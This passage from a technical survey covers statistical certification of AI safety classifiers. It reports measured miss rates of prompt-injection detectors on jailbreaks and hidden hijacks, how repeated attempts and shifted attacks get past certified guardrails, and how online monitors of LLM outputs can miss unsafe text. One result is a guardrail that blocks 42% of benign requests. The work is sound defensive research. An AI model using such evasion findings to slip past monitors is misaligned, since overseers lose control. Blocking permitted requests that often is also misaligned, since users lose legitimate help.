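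Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply description length to fine-tuned safety judges, models that classify a prompt and response as safe or unsafe. PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees that compare what a learner chose with a weighting fixed beforehand. The base model stays frozen, so only a small add-on, the adaptor, has to be described. On Llama-Guard-3-8B, the smallest adaptor has 32 numbers of 2 bits each, or 64 bits. Reconstructing them also required a 16-bit scaling factor for each layer, which added 512 bits. Sharing one factor across all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

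The certificate bounds the judge's error rate on new prompts and responses from the same source with 95% confidence. A second version bounds the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the judge's stated probabilities. The same labelled examples can be used for training and certification. In the study's tests of five judges on four benchmarks, the bounds were informative and often tight, and the shared scaling factor gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, data set and loss. But the error rate covers both classes together, so the certificate doesn't bound the FNR or the FPR. To bound one of these, an operator could apply the theorem to the attack examples alone, which would make n smaller.

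Reusing the training data also loosens the bound. By the study's formula, a judge that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples gets a bound of about 6.8% if its adaptor takes 80 bits, and 34% if it takes 576. If the operator trained on 500 of those examples and the judge made no mistakes on the other 500, the held-out bound would be 0.60%. Lamb and colleagues argue that holding out data is a serious drawback when labels are scarce, and that a held-out bound does little to explain why a judge generalizes. An operator who only wants the smallest certified error rate will usually do better by holding out data, unless training on fewer examples makes the judge much worse.

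### Fixed candidates and arriving data

Adaptive Learn then Test (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) solves a different problem from CRISP. It starts with a fixed list of candidates and collects data in rounds. As *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes it, each round tests only some of the candidates, so an operator can drop weak ones early and stop once the evidence is sufficient. CRISP instead keeps the data fixed while new candidates appear.

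The evidence takes the form of e-values, which behave like winnings from a bet. Suppose the operator starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that a filter's miss rate is above 2%. Each caught image multiplies the money by 1.01, and each miss multiplies it by 0.51. If the miss rate is above 2%, the money shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the filter misses nothing, the money reaches 20 units after 302 images, and each miss adds about 68 more images.

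The operator can check the result after every image and stop at any time. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this, but it needs only 149 error-free images to support the same claim. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends p-values for a single evaluation with a sample size fixed in advance, and e-values for testing in stages. Choosing among several candidates still requires a correction. With 100 candidates, a simple union bound would require each to reach 2,000 units instead of 20.

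### Buying fresh examples for each round

The simplest way to protect an adaptive search is to test each new configuration on unused examples. Each round then has its own calibration set, and with R rounds, each test runs at level δ/R. The table compares this with reusing one set, assuming a filter that misses nothing, a 2% target and one new configuration per round.

| Rounds | Fresh set for each round, total | One set, pass or fail only, stop at first pass | One set, pass or fail only, continue after a pass |
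|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,140 | 228 | 319 |
| 20 | 5,940 | 297 | 835 |
| 100 | 37,700 | 377 | 3,580 |

If the photo site split its 1,000 prohibited images into five fresh sets of 200, it could not certify the 2% target, because even a perfect score on 200 images is not enough at the 1% level. If it instead reused all 1,000 images and revealed only whether each filter passed or failed, a filter could miss 9 of them and still pass.

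If each round uses a fresh set, the operator can examine everything afterward, including the images that got through, and add those images to the training data. The operator can't learn from pass-or-fail answers why a filter failed. Guess-and-Check provides a little more information, but in CRISP the examples that guide each rewrite still come only from the training set. An operator who needs to study the misses can use separate labelled images and keep the calibration set for a few pass-or-fail checks.

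## What can still go wrong once the certified classifier is in use?

Suppose the photo site's filter is certified to have a robust FNR of at most 2% with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to one fixed filter and to images that come from the same source as the calibration set, are altered only within B(x), and are correctly labelled. Each of these conditions can fail after deployment. Some failures push the true error rate far above the bound, while others only make the bound higher than necessary.

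### Attacks that the calibration set did not contain

A larger calibration set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help against a new kind of attack. If the set contains only photographs, even a million of them give no evidence of how often the filter misses prohibited drawings.

Alterations outside B(x) raise the same problem. A certificate for distances up to 0.5 doesn't cover a picture rotated by a few degrees, because the rotation changes most of the pixels and usually moves the image much further than that. The true miss rate on such images could be as high as 100%, and the certificate would still be correct for the images it covers.

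Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how three released detectors of prompt injection perform when the attacks change. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). For each one, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts and kept it fixed. He tested the detectors first on 263 direct attacks from the same collection, then on 396 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and 210 instructions hidden in emails and tables. Of the hidden instructions, 60 inserted scams or misinformation, and the other 150 were hijacks, which made the model do something other than its task, such as answer in code. The table gives the miss rates.

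| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (no shift) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Hidden scams and misinformation | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hidden hijacks | 69% | 69% | 97% |

Before any shift, all three detectors missed more than half of the direct attacks. The thresholds depended only on harmless prompts, so the plain Clopper–Pearson formula applies to these misses and gives upper bounds of about 60%, 58% and 87%. The miss rates on hijacks are above all three bounds, while those on jailbreaks are far below them. A shift can therefore move the true error rate in either direction.

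The false alarm rate also varied with the type of input. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1% of the harmless direct prompts, 40% of the harmless documents, and 46% of the harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 15% of the harmless documents and 19% of the harmless prompts containing such words.

The detectors gave the missed attacks very low scores, averaging roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The thresholds were also very low, between 0.004 and 0.028, but Biswas checked that the misses were well below them. Sending borderline inputs to human reviewers would therefore have caught few of these attacks.

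*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that universal jailbreaks evolve gradually, but a fixed classifier trained on the first month of data eventually became ineffective.

### Adding the size of the shift to the bound

An operator who can limit how much the attacks change can extend the certificate. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. "The filter misses this image" is one such event, so

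FNR after the shift ≤ FNR before the shift + TV

with a cap at 100%. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the short proof for any loss between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, then, the site's FNR after a shift is at most 2% + TV. A method that controls only the average error rate over calibration sets gets less from the same argument. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out, its extended bound also holds only on average.

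The sum soon becomes too large to be useful as the distance grows. A distance of 2 percentage points doubles the site's bound from 2% to 4%, and a distance of 10 points raises it to 12%. No better formula exists without further assumptions, because the actual miss rate can come close to the sum. For example, if a new kind of image makes up 10% of attacks and the filter always misses it, a 2% miss rate rises to 11.8%.

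The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without access to the probability densities. According to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, a small sample of new inputs doesn't give an upper limit on the distance unless the operator can justify assumptions about how the inputs may change.

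Even a known distance may be a poor guide to how much the miss rate will rise. Biswas trained a separate classifier to distinguish direct attacks from each of the three other kinds. Given a random pair with one attack of each kind, it ranked them correctly at least 99% of the time in all three cases, which implies a total variation distance of at least 86%. At that distance, the formula's upper limit on the miss rate is 100% for all three kinds, even though the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks.

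One remedy is to give less weight to calibration examples that probably come from a different distribution, such as old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage from differences in distribution by a weighted sum of total variation distances, but its guarantee again holds only on average.

The operator can bound the FNR much more tightly if only the mix of known image types has changed. In an earlier example, drawings made up 5% of prohibited images, and the filter missed 40% of the drawings but no other prohibited images. If the share of drawings rises to 20%, the FNR rises from 2% to 8%, whereas the general formula allows up to 17%. The tighter calculation requires a reliable miss rate for each type.

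### A hundred attempts by the same person

A certified FNR is the chance that one random attack example gets through. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting through, then

P( at least one of N attempts succeeds ) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%. With p = 2% the figure is 87%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same image, resubmitting the image doesn't help, and the probability that at least one attempt succeeds stays at 1%. If different attempts succeed on different images, that probability can approach 100% with enough attempts. A 1% certificate for single attempts doesn't rule out either case.

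The robust FNR already allows for attempts with different versions in B(x), but the filter's random noise still gives an altered version of a robust image a small chance of getting through on each submission. In the earlier example, that chance was below 1 in 5,000. Over 1,000 submissions with fresh noise, the chance that at least one gets through can reach 18%.

Jawad and colleagues tested the guardrail prompts from their comparison against repeated attempts. They made up to 100 attempts with altered versions of each of 30 attacks from their test data, and counted an attack as missed if the guardrail allowed at least one attempt. The prompt that CRISP, their adaptive search, had certified for a 10% target missed at most 7% of the attacks throughout the 100 attempts. Two prompts from optimizers with no limit on missed attacks reached an 80% miss rate, one after 40 attempts and the other after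 100.

CRISP's prompt had missed 2% of ordinary test attacks. If repeated attempts had succeeded independently at that rate, they would have beaten it 87% of the time, so its answers to different versions of the same attack must have been closely related. It also blocked 42% of benign requests, compared with 10% and 12% for the other two prompts, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking more requests of every kind.

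Thirty attacks are too few to certify much. A 7% miss rate means 2 misses in 30, which gives a 95% upper bound of 19.5%. Even with no misses, the bound would be 9.5%. The difference between the prompts is better supported, since 24 misses in 30 give a lower bound of 64%. Jawad and colleagues call the test a diagnostic and state that their certificate doesn't extend to repeated queries.

An operator can get a valid certificate for repeated attempts by treating the whole series as one trial. They fix the number of attempts and the rule that produces each one, including how it reacts to a refusal. A calibration image then counts as a miss if any attempt in its series gets through, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies as before. Certifying a 2% limit takes 149 series without a success. At 100 attempts per series, that is 14,900 runs of the filter. The certificate covers only that procedure,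 and an attacker who makes 200 attempts or chooses alterations more cleverly may succeed more often.

### Alarms over a whole output

Some classifiers check a long output while a language model is still writing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that receives a safety score s_t after each step t, such as a word fragment, a line of reasoning or a reply. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. They define both errors over the whole output:

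false-alarm rate = P( s_t < λ at some step | the output is safe )

missed-detection rate = P( s_t ≥ λ at every step | the output is unsafe )

Both events depend only on the lowest score in the output, so the output counts as one trial, just as an image and all its altered versions did for the robust FNR. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration outputs are exchangeable with those in use, which means that reordering all of them together would not change their joint distribution.

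A certified error rate for single steps can't replace these definitions. If each step of a safe output had an independent 0.05% chance of an alarm, the monitor would interrupt 4.9% of safe 100-step outputs and 18% of safe 400-step outputs. More steps also give the monitor more chances to catch an unsafe output. So if outputs become longer after calibration, the false-alarm rate will tend to rise and the missed-detection rate will tend to fall.

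Limiting one type of error does not limit the other. In tests on two collections of harmful exchanges, the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on both. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs on the collection for which developers had specially tuned the scoring model, but fewer than 80% on the other, where a general safety classifier supplied the scores. The method of Schirmer and colleagues can limit missed detections instead, but this causes more false alarms.

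A low missed-detection rate doesn't limit how much of a harmful output the user sees before the alarm, because an alarm at the last step still counts as a detection. On mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps on average.

### Weak groups behind a good average

The operator may want a separate limit for each type of prohibited image, because a filter can have a low average error rate and still handle one type badly. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 10% of hidden misinformation and 83% of hidden instructions to translate, with 30 examples of each. Even the 10% figure is weak evidence, because three misses in 30 examples give an upper bound of 24%, or 31% if the bounds for all seven categories in that test must hold at once.

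Certifying each group separately means splitting both the data and δ among the groups. If the photo site's 1,000 prohibited images fall into ten equal groups, each group has 100 images and a failure probability of 0.5%. Even with no misses, the upper bound on a group's miss rate is 5.2%. A 2% limit for each group requires 263 error-free images per group, or 2,630 in total. If the operator also chooses among 100 configurations with a union bound, each group needs 491 error-free images.

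As with the two error rates, the operator can avoid dividing δ by testing only the joint claim that every group meets the limit. Each group then needs 149 error-free images, but if one group fails, the operator has no certificate for any group.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how often such certificates can be obtained from finite data. They study classifiers that act only when a reliability score is high enough, and they certify the error rate among served outputs rather than an FNR. The binomial calculation is the same as the one that gave the image filter's chances of passing. The table shows the number of served examples needed for an 80% chance of a certificate in each group, with a 10% error limit and δ = 5%.

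| Groups | True error rate | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of examples needed depends far more on the gap between the true error rate and the limit than on the correction for several groups. Fifty groups at a 5% error rate still need 22,500 examples in total, because each group needs its own 450.

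Merging groups makes certificates easier to obtain, and Priye and colleagues looked for the merges that would certify the most traffic. In simulations, a planner that knew the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple division into groups of similar size. A planner that used estimated rates gained only 0.5 points. The paper considers several causes for the shortfall, including the planner's tendency to favor merges that looked good by luck. In a separate set of simulations, proposing merges on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another gained 6.0 points.

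Merging a weak group with a strong one can also defeat the purpose of the certificate. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within meaningful categories of user request, the share of traffic that was certified fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. They recommend keeping groups separate where fairness or the law requires it. The same concern applies to false positives, and Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their overall pass rate for benign requests may hide unequal error rates across groups of users.

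### Rare attacks and daily false alarms

Even with a certified FPR of 1%, nearly every image the filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose the photo site receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are prohibited. With an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 2%, the filter blocks about 10,000 permitted images and 98 prohibited ones, so only about 1% of the blocked images are prohibited.

For half of the blocked images to be actually prohibited, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Certifying that rate for a configuration chosen in advance requires testing about 30,000 permitted images with no false positives.

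The FNR and FPR don't change if attacks become rarer, as long as the images within each class stay the same. The share of correct decisions among blocked images does change, and so does any certificate for the error rate among served outputs. In one experiment by Priye and colleagues, a classifier of user requests was meant to get 90% of its answers right. After the share of requests that fitted none of its categories rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Reweighting the calibration data to the new shares raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests.

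### A few wrong labels

When the certified rate is small, a few wrong labels can affect the bound more than the filter's real errors do. They can make the bound too high or too low, depending on the mistake. Suppose reviewers have marked 10 permitted images as prohibited, and a perfect filter allows them. The calibration set of 1,000 then has 10 apparent misses, and the bound is 1.7% instead of the 0.30% that correct labels would have given. The certificate is still valid, but it makes the filter look much worse than it is.

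Suppose reviewers overlook 1% of prohibited images and the filter misses all of those too. With 12 misses in 1,000, the bound is 1.94%, but it applies only to the 99% that reviewers recognize. The bound for all prohibited images is 0.99 × 1.94% + 1%, or about 2.9%. Adding calibration images doesn't reduce the added 1% as long as reviewers keep making the same mistake.

A prohibited image mislabeled as permitted raises the measured FPR if the filter correctly blocks it, because the block counts as a false alarm. One such label among 30,000 images is enough to prevent a certificate of 0.01%.

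Biswas found wrong labels in the BIPIA collection, the source of the hidden instructions. Many of its "attacks" are ordinary requests, such as recommending a book. A detector is arguably right to let these through, but early measurements counted them as missed attacks. After Biswas removed those categories and repeated the measurements, the detectors still missed many of the genuine attacks.

Reviewers correcting the labels should recheck a random sample of both classes without seeing the filter's decisions. If they recheck only the filter's misses, they can remove misses from the count but can't find prohibited images that were labeled as permitted.

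### When to calibrate again

Any change to the classifier requires a new calibration, even if the threshold stays the same. Such changes include retraining, editing a system prompt and replacing the underlying model. Changes to the software that runs the model can also require recalibration. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) certifies settings that speed up text generation, and its guarantee applies to the batching policy (how the system groups requests) used during calibration. The paper treats a new batching policy as a distribution shift that requires recalibration.

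Changes outside the classifier are also reasons to recalibrate. Jawad and colleagues name a different mix of attacks and a different population of users. If the site changes what it prohibits, the labels change too. If someone discovers an alteration that reliably beats the filter, B(x) was too small. A single missed image is not a reason to recalibrate, because a 2% certificate allows for misses.

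Waiting for a visible rise in errors before recalibrating is risky. Suppose the site labels a fresh random sample of 200 prohibited images each month and recalibrates if the filter misses 6 or more. If the true FNR is still 1%, chance alone triggers a recalibration in 1.6% of months. If the FNR triples to 3%, the rule detects the rise in 56% of months. Priye and colleagues simulated a subtler change, in which 2.5% of a classifier's confident correct answers became wrong. Their monitor detected it within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs. It therefore makes sense to recalibrate on a fixed schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed.

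A new calibration needs new labelled examples from current traffic, including images that the filter let through. Each new certificate also has its own chance δ of being false. With twelve monthly certificates at δ = 5%, the chance that at least one is false can reach 46% if the samples are independent. Using δ/12 for each certificate keeps that chance to at most 5% for the year, but raises the number of error-free images needed to certify a 2% limit from 149 to 272.

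Recalibration can also leave the classifier abstaining on many requests. When Priye and colleagues turned 5% of confident correct answers into errors, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the target, but the classifier answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate.

A new threshold can help only to the extent that the scores still separate the two classes. Biswas reset the detectors' thresholds using harmless documents of the new kind, again aiming for 1% false alarms, and the detectors missed between 68% and 100% of the hidden attacks. A general language model used as a detector missed 81% of hijacks at its old threshold, but it still scored a random hijack above a random harmless document 91% of the time. Lowering that model's threshold could catch more attacks, but the other detectors need retraining or replacement.
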